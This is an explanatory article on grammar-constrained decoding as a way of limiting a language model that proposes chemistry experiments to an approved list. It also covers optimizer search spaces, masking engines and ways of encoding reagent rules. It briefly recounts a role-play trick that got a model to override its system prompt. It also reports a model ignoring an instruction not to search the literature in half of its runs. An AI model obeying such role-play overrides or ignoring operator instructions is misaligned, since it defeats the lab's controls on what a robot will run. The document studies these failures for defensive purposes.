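# Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Language Models That Propose Chemistry Experiments: What a Closed List of Options Guarantees and What It Costs

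## Free-text proposals and the fixed search space of an optimizer

Grammar-constrained decoding makes a language model's finished text follow a fixed set of rules. At each step, software blocks every continuation that would break them. Programmers use the technique mainly to get output that other programs can read without errors. Chemists who let language models choose experiments can also encode a list of approved experiments in the rules, so that the model can propose only what is on the list. Older optimization algorithms for chemistry have always had this restriction. It matters most in a laboratory where a robot carries out proposals that no person has read.

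### Closed-loop campaigns

A chemist who wants a higher yield from a reaction usually runs it many times with different catalysts, solvents, temperatures and amounts, using each result to choose the next conditions. Such a series of experiments, aimed at one goal, is called a campaign. Self-driving laboratories automate the whole campaign. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their cycle: represent what is known so far, select the next experiment, translate it into a protocol that machines can execute, run it, analyze the data, update the model and start again. The person, optimization algorithm or language model that selects the next experiment is called the proposer.

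In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues ran such a loop at the University of Liverpool. A language model chose mixtures that release hydrogen from water under light, sixteen vials at a time. A small program passed each batch to the laboratory's software, and a mobile robot carried the vials between stations that weighed powders, dispensed liquids, flushed the air and sealed the caps, lit the samples, and measured the hydrogen. The program then sent the measurements back, and their arrival triggered the next batch.

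A closed loop does not need a language model. In 2020 a mobile robot ran 688 photocatalyst experiments over eight days, with a Bayesian optimizer proposing them. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, present this case as a baseline for newer systems. Many recent laboratories combine a language model with an optimizer. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, had a language-model agent set up and supervise a Bayesian optimizer, which raised the yield of a flow-chemistry reaction from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments. In a combined system, the component that writes the final choice determines what can reach the instrument.

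### What a language model is able to output

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a piece of text that is often only part of a word. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a collection of conditional probability distributions: for every string written so far, the model gives a probability to each possible next symbol, including a special symbol that ends the text. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps:

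p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The individual probabilities come from a function called softmax. The network computes a score zᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model computes each token's probability from the exponential of its score, which is always positive, so even a token with a very low score has a nonzero probability. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string has some chance of appearing, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out.

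The reachable set of a proposer is the set of all experiments it can output. For an unconstrained language model, this is practically everything that text can describe, including any named substance, in any amount, at any temperature. The maximum output length limits the set somewhat, and many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling one. But that cutoff depends on the model's own scores, so it does not exclude a forbidden solvent that the model ranks highly.

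Listing the permitted chemicals in the prompt and forbidding all others makes unwanted outputs rarer but does not rule them out. The list only changes the text on which the model conditions its probabilities, and softmax still gives each unwanted output a probability above zero.

In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) told the models in simulated campaigns to suggest only the ten available chemicals. The instruction did not cover the recommendations for future work at the end of each run. There the models typically suggested changes such as new additives, so they were capable of proposing chemicals outside the list.

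In the same study, Cissé and colleagues also used an attached file to instruct GPT-5, then a high-end reasoning model, not to search the literature. It complied throughout in only 10 of 20 runs. This suggests that nobody should treat a written instruction as a barrier. The figure doesn't estimate how often a model names an unlisted reagent, because it measures use of a search tool and the instruction was in an attachment.

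*The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (Kitchin, 2025) showed that a user can deliberately get a model to ignore the instruction. The example involved a coloured lamp with a light sensor that students operate over the internet. A system prompt (the standing text that a developer puts before the conversation) described the available instruments and asked the model to recommend the best one. The user then asked the model to play an incompetent assistant who knew only an imaginary device called a WhirlyGig, and the model recommended the WhirlyGig. Kitchin thinks a stronger system prompt might help but doubts that anyone can rule out such an answer. The trick is crude and the model dates from 2024. Better training makes this kind of failure less likely, which is enough for many purposes.

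It may not be enough over a long campaign. In the later phases of the Liverpool work, the model had a budget of ten batches, or 160 experiments. If each proposal independently had a 1% chance of straying from the list, the chance of at least one stray proposal in 160 would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%.

Free-text proposals can also be unusable. In one of Cissé and colleagues' runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed several times to produce correctly formatted starting points, so the software used random ones for the first fifty experiments. The run ended at a hydrogen production rate of 9.25 µmol per hour, compared with an average of 20.7 for that model.

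### How Bayesian optimization chooses the next experiment

With Bayesian optimization, the user has to draw the boundary before anything else can happen. The method suits problems in which each evaluation is slow or expensive. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, has in mind functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate, and a chemical reaction fits that description well. Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, applied it to a nickel-catalysed Suzuki reaction, which joins two carbon fragments. Their procedure went like this:

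1. Chemists define the search space. They write down the reagents, solvents and temperatures that they consider plausible, and software combines them. It drops impractical combinations, such as a temperature above the solvent's boiling point, and unsafe ones, such as sodium hydride with the solvent DMSO. The space for the nickel reaction held 88,000 conditions.
2. An algorithm spreads the first batch of experiments widely across that space, and the laboratory runs them.
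3. A surrogate model, here a Gaussian process, learns from the results. For every condition in the space it predicts the outcome and says how uncertain the prediction is.
4. An acquisition function turns prediction and uncertainty into a score for every condition, and the best-scoring ones fill the next plate. The laboratory runs the plate, the surrogate takes in the new results, and the scoring starts over until progress stalls or the budget runs out.

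The acquisition function keeps the method from repeating its best guess. One common choice is expected improvement, EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f\*, 0)], where f(x) is the unknown yield at condition x and f\* is the best yield so far. If the best yield so far is 60%, the surrogate might predict 62% for condition A with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 55% for condition B with a standard deviation of 15 points. Assuming the predictions follow normal distributions, the expected improvement is about 2.0 points for A and 3.8 for B. The optimizer picks B, despite its lower predicted yield, because B's actual yield might be far above 60%.

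An optimizer always chooses from within its search space, whatever the scores are. *Bayesian Optimization for General Reaction Conditions* (2025) defines the acquisition function over an input space 𝒳, from which it selects the next point xₖ₊₁ ∈ 𝒳. Noisy measurements or a badly fitted surrogate will lead to a poor choice, but still one from 𝒳. The set of points the optimizer can reach is therefore known before the first experiment, because the user entered it. *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization* sums up the scientist's part in a fully closed loop as "define the search space, and then press 'go'".

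A fixed search space can be infinite. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), the search space of one test problem consists of six ranges, including temperature from 0 to 150 °C, pressure from 1 to 10 bar and residence time from 1 to 180 minutes. This space contains infinitely many points, but it is easy to see that any point at 160 °C lies outside it.

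This does not mean that an optimizer has better chemical judgment than a language model. Sin and colleagues' optimizer could not propose sodium hydride in DMSO because a filter had already removed that pair from the search space. If the filter had left it in, the acquisition function would have scored it like any other condition.

### Reachable set, vetted list and safe set

An optimizer's search space is often also the set of experiments that people have approved, so it is easy to confuse what the optimizer can reach with what is approved and what is safe. Kumar and colleagues, for example, define the fourth of their five levels of laboratory autonomy as working "within a predefined safe domain", but defining a domain in advance does not make it safe. Distinguishing these ideas requires two more terms besides the reachable set.

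The vetted list is the finite set of experiments that people have reviewed and approved for a campaign, though they will rarely have read every entry. The file that defined the Liverpool experiment listed 25 ingredients and a handful of rules, such as adding liquids in steps of 0.25 mL up to a total of 5 mL, using at most ten ingredients per vial, and never combining acid and base. The thirteen liquids alone allow about 573 million combinations of volumes before the other rules exclude some. People can check the ingredients and rules, but there are too many combinations to check one at a time.

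The approved list can also differ from the one that the software enforces. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses which reaction samples to inject into an analytical instrument. A researcher first approves a set of limits, including the allowed wells and the number of injections. About twenty minutes after approving one campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, which required more injections. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the limit was raised from 20 to 30 directly in the campaign record. The software then enforced a limit that had not gone through the approval workflow.

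The safe set contains every experiment that would cause no harm, whether or not anyone has listed it. No one knows the full set, but chemists know many experiments that belong in it and many that don't. The vetted list is their attempt to include only experiments from the safe set.

With R for the reachable set, V for the vetted list and S for the safe set, one can ask three questions about any proposer:

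- Do all its proposals fall in the vetted list (R ⊆ V)?
- Does the vetted list lie inside the safe set (V ⊆ S)?
- Does the vetted list contain the experiments worth finding?

If the answers to the questions about R ⊆ V and V ⊆ S are both yes, then R ⊆ S and no proposal can do harm when the laboratory carries it out as written. Each answer can be no while the others are yes. For example, suppose a chemist is looking for conditions for a reaction that needs a base. The shelf holds two bases, potassium carbonate and sodium hydride, and two solvents, DMSO and THF. The heating block has settings for 25 and 50 °C. The chemist looks at each item, finds nothing wrong with it, and approves all eight combinations as the vetted list.

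An unconstrained language model proposes caesium carbonate in acetonitrile at 50 °C, which is not on the list, so R ⊆ V fails. An optimizer that searches only the eight experiments could not propose it. Neither could a language model under a correctly built mask, the step in grammar-constrained decoding that sets the probability of every disallowed next token to zero. Someone who knows no chemistry could confirm both of these limits by examining the software.

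Two of the eight approved experiments, however, put sodium hydride into DMSO, a combination that Sin and colleagues treat as unsafe. Both the optimizer and the masked model can propose these experiments while complying fully with the list. V ⊆ S fails here because the chemist reviewed each item separately, and the danger comes from combining them. Finding the mistake requires chemical knowledge, since a stricter mask would only enforce the same list more reliably.

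Suppose the chemist notices and strikes out both entries. A proposer can then choose only from the six harmless experiments that remain. Suppose also that none of the six gives a yield above 40%, while caesium carbonate in acetonitrile would have safely given 90%. Even the most skilled proposer could not get more than 40%, because the mask is designed to block the best experiment available, which is safe but not on the vetted list.

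This also happens in real campaigns. Möller and colleagues asked their agent to bring a contact angle, which measures how far a droplet spreads on a surface, to within one degree of 65°. The agent lowered the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, concluded that the target was probably out of reach with the reagents on hand, and recommended changing the formulation.

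## How a grammar blocks tokens that lead outside the list

Each entry on a vetted list is a whole experiment, but a language model writes one token at a time. To keep the finished text on the list, software called a constrained-decoding engine checks at each step which tokens in the vocabulary would still leave a way to complete an allowed entry.

### The masking loop

The engine prepares once and then repeats the same few steps for every token:

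1. Before generation starts, the engine compiles the grammar. It turns the written rules into a machine made of states, where each state determines what may come next.
2. The engine reads the text so far and moves to the matching state.
3. It finds all the tokens that can still lead to a complete allowed string and gives each of them a 1 in the mask. Every other token gets a 0. The token that ends the text gets a 1 only if the text is already complete.
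4. The model computes its scores as usual, and the software sets the probability of every token with a 0 to zero.
5. The software renormalizes. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
6. The sampler draws a token. If it is the end token, the output is finished. Otherwise the software appends the token to the text and returns to step 2.

Apart from the compiling, this is the outline that Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, give for most methods of this kind. Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, define the mask itself exactly. Let L be the set of allowed strings and x the text so far:

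- An ordinary token v gets a 1 if there is some string y, possibly empty, for which x followed by v and y is in L.
- An end token gets a 1 if x itself is in L.

With mᵢ for the mask value of token i and zᵢ for its score, the masked probability is

q(i) = mᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ mⱼ · exp(zⱼ)

This is the softmax formula with the blocked tokens removed from both the numerator and the sum. Engines usually get the same result by replacing each blocked score with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Multiplying the score by zero would not work, because exp(0) = 1.

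Allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities, as Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, point out. If one allowed token was twice as likely as another before masking, it still is afterwards. (This holds for single steps. Over a whole entry, masking can shift the model's preferences, because each step ignores how probable the later tokens are, as *GrammarRL* (2026) notes.)

Unlike an instruction in the prompt, a mask removes a token from the set that the sampler can draw from, which *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) calls the support. It does not change the model's weights. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an early general account, the technique works with any method of choosing tokens, provided the software can access the whole probability distribution at every step.

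### Four allowed bases

Suppose the vetted list for a campaign allows four bases: sodium carbonate, sodium acetate, potassium carbonate and potassium phosphate. The engine can store them as a prefix tree, in which entries that begin alike share a path. The root splits into sodium and potassium, then sodium splits into carbonate and acetate, and potassium into carbonate and phosphate. Every path from the root to a tip spells one allowed base. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) uses the same structure to keep a retrieval model from producing identifiers of items that don't exist or are out of date.

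For now, we assume that each word is a single token. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the sampler happens to draw "potassium" and then "phosphate".

| Text so far | Probabilities before masking | Tokens with a 1 | Probabilities after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | caesium 50%, potassium 30%, sodium 10%, others 10% | sodium, potassium | potassium 75%, sodium 25% |
| potassium | tert-butoxide 50%, carbonate 27%, phosphate 9%, acetate 8%, others 6% | carbonate, phosphate | carbonate 75%, phosphate 25% |
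| potassium phosphate | end of text 60%, tribasic 25%, others 15% | end of text | end of text 100% |

Without the mask, the model would most often have started with caesium. In the second row the mask blocks "acetate" but allows it after "sodium". The mask depends on the whole text so far, so it can enforce combinations as well as single words. It also blocks the end token after "potassium", because that word alone is not an entry in the list.

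*Decode-Time Grammars* measures how much choice a mask leaves by adding the base-2 logarithms of the number of allowed tokens at each step. Here the mask allows two tokens, then two, then one, which gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits, just enough to tell four entries apart. An unrestricted choice from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 17 bits at every step.

Real vocabularies also contain fragments of words, so the engine has to follow the tree character by character. At the start, tokens such as "s", "so" and "pot" would get a 1 too. After "sodium ", the engine would allow "carbon", because "ate" can follow, but not "bi", because no entry begins with "sodium bi".

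### Why every finished output is on the list

The guarantee follows by induction on the number of tokens. After every step, the text so far is the beginning of at least one entry on the list.

- **Start.** Before the first token the text is empty, and an empty text is the beginning of every entry. (The list must have at least one.)
- **Step.** Suppose the claim holds after t tokens. The mask leaves a nonzero probability only for ordinary tokens that turn the text into the beginning of some entry. The sampler cannot draw a token of probability zero, so the claim also holds after t + 1 tokens.
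- **End.** Generation finishes only when the sampler draws the end token. That token has a nonzero probability only when the text so far is itself an entry. So every finished output is an entry on the list.

This proves that the reachable set R is contained in the vetted list V (R ⊆ V). *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves the same result for any context-free grammar, a broader kind of rule set described below.

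The proof does not depend on the scores. A different prompt changes the scores, a different temperature divides them by another number, and a different random seed changes which of the remaining tokens the sampler draws, but a blocked token's probability stays at zero. Kitchin prompted a model to recommend the imaginary WhirlyGig, but the same approach would only produce one of the four bases from a masked model.

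With a finite list, generation also cannot get stuck or run forever. If the text so far is only the beginning of an entry, the engine can allow a token that adds the next character, provided the vocabulary can spell any text, for instance because it includes every character as its own token. Each ordinary token adds at least one character, and the longest of the four names has 19 characters, so the output is complete after at most 20 tokens, including the end token.

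The proof rests on three assumptions. The first is that the compiler translates the list correctly. If the compiled machine accepts strings that aren't on the list, the proof still holds, but only for the strings the machine accepts, not for the intended list. If the machine rejects some entries, the model loses those options, but this error lets nothing new in. Some engines have accepted the first kind of error, which is more serious, to gain speed. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that SynCode, an earlier engine, checks only the first two grammar elements in each token and therefore lets certain invalid tokens through.

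The software must also apply the mask at every step, since a single unmasked token can take the text off the list. Finally, generation must finish. If a length limit stops the model after one word, the output may be "sodium", which begins two entries on the list but on its own names a metal that reacts violently with water. Laboratory software should discard any output that does not end with the end token. The proof does not cover how deployed engines fall short of these assumptions.

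### Finite lists and nested structures

A finite list has only finitely many beginnings, so it needs only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and labelled arrows between them. Each character moves the machine along one arrow. A prefix tree is already such a machine. The tree for the four bases has 52 nodes when written out character by character, but the engine can merge nodes that have the same possible continuations. For example, only "arbonate" can follow "sodium c" or "potassium c", so one state can serve for both. Merging all such nodes leaves 35 states.

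The list can be long. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* confined a model to 2.7 million names of people, places and things from the database Wikidata. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) describes an engine specialized for flat lists that could handle up to tens of thousands of entries in practice, while general engines managed hundreds. It compiled its lists in under a tenth of a second, the time per step stayed constant, and all its outputs were valid. Its authors add that the accuracy of the choice still depends on the model.

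A finite automaton can't handle entries that nest to any depth. In a recipe format, for example, a step might contain further steps in brackets, and those might contain steps of their own. To close the brackets correctly, the automaton has to track how many are open, which takes a separate state for each depth. With no limit on depth, it would need infinitely many states.

A context-free grammar can describe such formats because its rules may refer to themselves. For example, the rule S → aSb | ε, where ε is the empty string, produces any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The corresponding machine is a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. In Dong and colleagues' version, the machine puts a marker on the stack when it enters a rule and removes the marker when it finishes the rule, so the stack shows which rules are unfinished.

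Designers can avoid the need for a stack by capping the nesting depth. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) constrained programs' requests to online services. They expanded self-referring data structures to three levels, which was enough for every task in their tests. An experiment with a fixed number of fields doesn't need unlimited nesting either.

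### Tokens that straddle word boundaries

Grammars use words and punctuation marks as their basic units, but the tokens in a model's vocabulary often don't line up with these units. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) describes this misalignment as a main source of correctness failures in constrained decoding.

Many vocabularies store a word together with the space before it, so " carbonate" is one token. If a chemist writes the grammar for a base as a metal, a space and an anion, that token covers two grammar elements. An engine that matches each token against a single element would reject it and force the model to write a bare space and then "carbonate", a sequence that is rare in the model's training text.

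The finished text is the same in both cases, but the model may perform worse after such an odd sequence of tokens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured the effect on school-level mathematics problems, with the answers written in the data format JSON. Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, solved 41.5% of the problems without constraints, 30.8% under a naive mask that blocked straddling tokens, and 41.8% under a mask that allowed them. Both masks required the same format, so the drop came from how the engine handled tokens.

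An engine can also allow tokens it should block. Suppose the text so far is "sodium carbon" and the vocabulary contains the token "ated". The first three letters of the token complete the entry "sodium carbonate". An engine that stopped checking there would let the model write "sodium carbonated", which is not on the list. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025), the guarantee holds only if the engine works out how the model's tokens line up with the grammar's.

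An engine can handle a token that spans two grammar elements by checking every character and continuing into the second element when the first is complete. *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026) gives an example from code generation. One model's vocabulary has a token that contains the keyword "module" and the space after it. The engine uses the first part to complete the keyword and keeps the space as the start of the next element.

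Some engines work on bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than on characters. The degree sign in "80 °C" takes two bytes in the common encoding UTF-8, and a tokenizer may put them in different tokens. Dong and colleagues' XGrammar handles such split characters by running its automaton on bytes. Li and colleagues found that some of the wrong rejections in their tests came from a component that assumed every character fits within one token.

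Because vocabularies contain overlapping pieces, a model can also split the same text into tokens in several ways. For example, "[[[" may be one token, two or three. Even two tokens with different numbers can have the same spelling, as *GRID* (2026) notes, so the mask needs a value for each token number. The containment proof still holds because it concerns only the text, but the split does affect efficiency. In a case that *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) examined, a masked model that always took the most likely token started with a single space instead of a longer token, kept using shorter tokens, and wrote about 40% more tokens in total.

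### How engines keep the cost low

Finding the allowed tokens takes a lot of computation if the engine parses the whole text again for every candidate token at every step, and the vocabularies of current model families range from about 128,000 tokens (Llama 3) to 262,000 (Gemma 3).

The first improvement was to work out the allowed tokens before generation. PICARD, a 2021 tool for database queries, still ran a parser alongside the model. Outlines, from 2023, compiled patterns into a finite automaton and computed which tokens each state allows, so during generation it only had to look up the mask. This suits finite lists well because the number of states is fixed.

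A pushdown automaton's stack can grow without limit, so no engine can prepare a mask for every possible stack in advance. XGrammar, from 2024, stores answers in advance only for tokens that can be allowed or blocked by looking at the top of the stack, which are most of them. The rest depend on what lies deeper in the stack, so the engine checks them during decoding, which is slower. For example, a token made of two closing brackets is allowed only if at least two brackets are open. With Llama 3.1 and a grammar for JSON, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens needed this check, and a further analysis of the grammar cut the number to 120.

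Li and colleagues removed the slower check in 2026. They proved that for any token, a finite automaton can recognize all the stacks that allow it. Their method, parser stack classification, merges the automata for all tokens into one. At each step this automaton reads the stack once and ends in a state with a precomputed mask, so the time per step no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary. The method covers only deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to pursue two readings at once, but most programming languages and JSON formats have such grammars.

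The authors measured the average time to compute one mask on a single processor thread, using the Llama 3 vocabulary. The JSON column covers 1,000 schemas, which describe the fields and values an output may contain.

| Engine | JSON schemas (microseconds per token) | Java code (microseconds per token) |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26,258 | 309,514 |
| Formatron | failed | 393,540 |
| GreatGramma | 8,556 | 21,403 |
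| LLGuidance | 72.7 | 1,352 |
| Parser stack classification | 2.3 | 2.4 |

XGrammar looks far slower here than its developers' report of near-zero overhead suggests. Part of the gap may come from the grammars, which Li and colleagues converted by hand into XGrammar's format. Alpay and Senturk show that two grammars for the same strings always produce the same masks but can require very different amounts of computation. In their example, a grammar for any sequence of a's and b's can add one letter at a time, which keeps the work per letter constant. It can also join two shorter sequences, but then the parser has to record every way of splitting the text, and the hundredth letter alone adds 4,950 possibilities.

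The fast method requires preparation, which took about 28 seconds and 3 GiB of memory for an average JSON schema, and 78 minutes and 255 GiB for the database language SQL. In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) also prepare in advance, by compressing the set of tokens that the engine has to search. On the hardest grammars, generation then takes 1.2 to 2 times as long as it does without constraints.

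Engines that prepare in advance are at a disadvantage when the grammar arrives or changes at the last moment. *XGrammar-2* (2026) addresses this problem. When new rules arrive in the middle of an output, the engine built by Hua and colleagues revises only the parts of its record that those rules affect, which made updates about eleven times faster than starting over. An update can add strings to the allowed list but can't remove any.

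Decoding speed hardly matters in a chemistry laboratory, though it matters a great deal to companies that serve many users at once. For a 300-token proposal, the slowest JSON figure in the table adds about eight seconds and the fastest adds less than a thousandth of a second, while the reaction may take hours. A laboratory can also prepare its grammar once and use it for the whole campaign.

### What masking fixed in requests to web services

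Maninger and colleagues measured which errors masking removes and which it leaves in a task that resembles choosing from a list of reagents. Programs send requests to an online service through its web API. The API's specification lists the valid endpoints, each an address combined with a method such as GET or POST, and the arguments each endpoint accepts. The model reads an instruction in plain English and has to write a request with the right endpoint and arguments.

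The main test had 395 tasks, one for each endpoint in the specifications of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The researchers turned the specifications into constraints automatically, ran the generated code in a closed environment and compared each request with the correct one. They applied masks to 23 open models.

Without masking, the models that could produce working code invented 31% of their endpoints on average. Putting the relevant parts of the specification into the prompt reduced invented endpoints by 82%, and masking reduced them to zero for every model. Masking also eliminated invented arguments, which had appeared in 39% of requests when the researchers supplied the correct endpoint.

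Fully correct requests became more common too, rising from an average of 13% to 28%, or from 26% to 57% with the endpoint supplied. The detailed results for Code Llama 70B, the best open model in the test without a supplied endpoint, show what happened to the errors:

| Share of the 395 tasks | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endpoint | 59% | 57% |
| Existing but wrong endpoint | 14% | 24% |
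| Invented endpoint | 27% | 0% |
| Code did not run | 0% | 19% |
| *Entire request correct* | *30%* | *50%* |

The mask improved this model's arguments but did not help it find the right endpoint. With the mask, the model produced wrong but existing endpoints or code that did not run instead of invented endpoints. Among requests with the correct endpoint, about half were correct throughout without the mask and nearly nine in ten with it. The constraints ruled out invented arguments and prevented the model from closing the argument list before it had supplied all the required arguments.

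Of the 75 masked outputs that did not run, 38 were incomplete, 34 caused an error when executed, and 3 timed out because the search for an allowed token took too long. Another model, CodeT5+ 6B, reached a dead end in 31 tasks, with no allowed token left. An exact mask over a finite list rules out dead ends if every entry can be built from tokens in the vocabulary. Maninger and colleagues' engine, however, applied several sets of rules at once and allowed only tokens that none of them rejected.

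For a laboratory, a listed but unsuitable reagent is a bigger problem than an incomplete proposal. Software can discard an incomplete proposal and request another, but a proposal with an unsuitable reagent passes every format check, so the robot runs the experiment.

The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would choose better. The zeros don't depend on the model, but they cover only what the constraints express. Maninger and colleagues' constraints checked the type of each argument's value but not its range. The Google Calendar specification limits a page of results to 250 entries, but only in the text of a description, so the mask would have allowed a request for 5,000.

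## Writing reagents, combinations and conditions as a grammar

A mask enforces only what its rules express, so someone has to turn the chemists' approval into rules. Developers often write rules for structured output as a schema, in a standard notation called JSON Schema. The easiest way to restrict a field there is an enum, a fixed list from which the value must come. For a coupling reaction, a chemist might write four of them:

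```
solvent:      DMF, DMSO, THF, 2-MeTHF, toluene, anisole
base:         NaH, Na2CO3, NaOAc, K2CO3, K3PO4
catalyst:     A, B, C, D
temperature:  25, 40, 60, 85, 100   (°C)
```

NaH is sodium hydride, a very strong base. The other four are the milder carbonates, acetate and phosphate from the earlier example.

### Separate enums allow every combination

Each enum restricts only its own field, so the model can combine any solvent with any base, catalyst and temperature, which makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 600 possible experiments. Even if the chemist carefully checked all 20 values, that doesn't mean they approved all 600 combinations.

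Chemists face the same choice when they set up an optimizer. *Search Spaces*, a guide to Merck KGaA's open-source optimization package BayBE, describes two ways to build a search space from discrete values. One command forms the Cartesian product, meaning every combination of the values. The other reads a table and keeps only its rows. The guide's table has three rows: (2, 5, 9), (3, 4, 7) and (3, 6, 9). Its columns contain two, three and two different values, so a separate enum for each column would allow 12 rows, nine of which are not in the table.

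### Sodium hydride and DMF

Some of the 600 combinations are dangerous even though chemists routinely use each ingredient. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Chemical Datasheet* for sodium hydride notes that the compound can react explosively with DMSO and that its reaction with DMF runs away when heated.

*Potential Explosion Hazards with Using DMSO and DMF in Chemical Reactions* (Yang, 2020) reports measurements from a calorimeter that warms a small sealed sample and records when it starts to heat itself. A mixture of DMF with 9.5% sodium hydride began to heat itself at 76.1 °C. With 24.6% sodium hydride, self-heating began at 39.8 °C, and the temperature climbed by up to 635 °C per minute. A mixture with DMSO burst a test cell whose average burst pressure was 14,500 psi, nearly a thousand times atmospheric pressure.

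The lower of the two DMF figures is below four of the five temperatures in the example, so barring the pair only at the hottest settings would not be enough. The chemist therefore forbids it at every temperature. The milder bases are less of a concern because, in Yang's data, a mixture of DMSO and potassium carbonate began to decompose at 257 °C, far above any temperature on the list.

Reports that sodium hydride can explode when mixed with DMF or similar solvents go back to the 1960s. Sheng and Yang report in *Explosion Hazards of Sodium Hydride with Polar Aprotic Solvents* that four major organic chemistry journals still publish more than 120 papers a year that use these mixtures. A language model's training text probably contains many of these procedures, so the model may well propose combining sodium hydride with one of these solvents.

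Separate enums for base and solvent can exclude sodium hydride in DMF or DMSO only if the base or both solvents are deleted. Deleting sodium hydride would remove 120 experiments to prevent the 40 that combine it with either solvent, and deleting both solvents would remove 200.

### From 600 experiments to 480

Instead, the chemist writes two rules about combinations:

- Sodium hydride may not go into DMF or DMSO. This removes 1 base × 2 solvents × 4 catalysts × 5 temperatures = 40 experiments.
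- THF boils at 66 °C and 2-MeTHF at about 80 °C, so neither may run at 85 or 100 °C. This removes 2 solvents × 2 temperatures × 5 bases × 4 catalysts = 80 experiments.

That leaves 600 − 40 − 80 = 480. The subtraction works because the rules concern different solvents, so no experiment breaks both.

Counting the allowed experiments often goes wrong when rules overlap. BayBE's *Example for using exclusion constraints in discrete searchspaces* combines 8 solvents, 5 speeds, 15 temperatures and 4 pressures into 2,400 experiments. It then bars two solvents from temperatures above 151, two others from pressures above 5, and all pressures below 3 from temperatures above 120. Separately, these rules would remove 280, 150 and 960 experiments, and subtracting all three figures leaves 1,010. BayBE's count is 1,150, because 140 experiments break both the first and last rules and simple subtraction removes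 them twice.

For each rule, the example script also counts the remaining entries that break it, and every count is zero. A laboratory can check a grammar the same way by expanding it into the full list, counting the entries, and testing each one against the original rules.

### A grammar that branches on the solvent

In both of the chemist's rules, the solvent decides what else is permissible. The solvents fall into three groups, and the grammar gives each group its own branch:

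```
experiment   →  no_hydride   mild_base  catalyst  any_temp
             |  low_boiling  any_base   catalyst  low_temp
             |  other        any_base   catalyst  any_temp

no_hydride   →  "DMF "  | "DMSO "
low_boiling  →  "THF "  | "2-MeTHF "
other        →  "toluene " | "anisole "
mild_base    →  "Na2CO3 " | "NaOAc " | "K2CO3 " | "K3PO4 "
any_base     →  mild_base | "NaH "
catalyst     →  "A " | "B " | "C " | "D "
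low_temp     →  "25" | "40" | "60"
any_temp     →  low_temp | "85" | "100"
```

The arrow means "consists of", the vertical bar means "or", and the text in quotation marks is what the model writes. The three branches allow 160 (2 × 4 × 4 × 5), 120 (2 × 5 × 4 × 3) and 200 (2 × 5 × 4 × 5) experiments, for the same total of 480.

After the model writes "DMF ", the engine is in the first branch. It allows the token "Na", because "Na2CO3" and "NaOAc" both begin that way, but blocks "NaH". After "THF ", it allows "NaH" and later blocks "85" and "100". JSON Schema can express the same rules by using the keyword anyOf to list three alternative objects, each with its own enums.

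The grammar can describe the same 480 experiments with its fields in any order, but the order affects the grammar's size. If the solvent came last, the grammar would need four branches, one for each combination of base (hydride or mild) and temperature (low or high), because each combination allows a different set of solvents.

Four branches instead of three is a small difference, but the gap can grow quickly. Suppose ten other fields each have one value that is unsuitable in one solvent, and that solvent is different for each field. If the solvent comes first, 11 branches are enough, one for each of the ten solvents and one for all the rest. If it comes last, the grammar has to distinguish every possible combination of the ten unsuitable values that could already have been chosen, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these. It is therefore best to begin with the field that appears in the most rules.

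The order also determines which part of a forbidden pair the model has to replace. A model that favours sodium hydride in DMF would write "DMF" under this grammar and then have to pick a milder base. If the base came first, it could write "NaH" and then have to pick another solvent. Both orders exclude the pair, but they can lead to quite different experiments.

### Three encodings of the same list

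A third option is to number the approved experiments from E001 to E480 and let the model output only one of these identifiers. Ordinary software then looks up the conditions in a table. The encodings compare as follows:

| | Separate enums | Branching rules | One identifier per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 values | 20 values in 9 rules | 480 rows |
| Experiments allowed | 600 | 480 | 480 |
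| Adding another mild base | 1 value, 120 more experiments | 1 value, 104 more experiments | 104 new rows |
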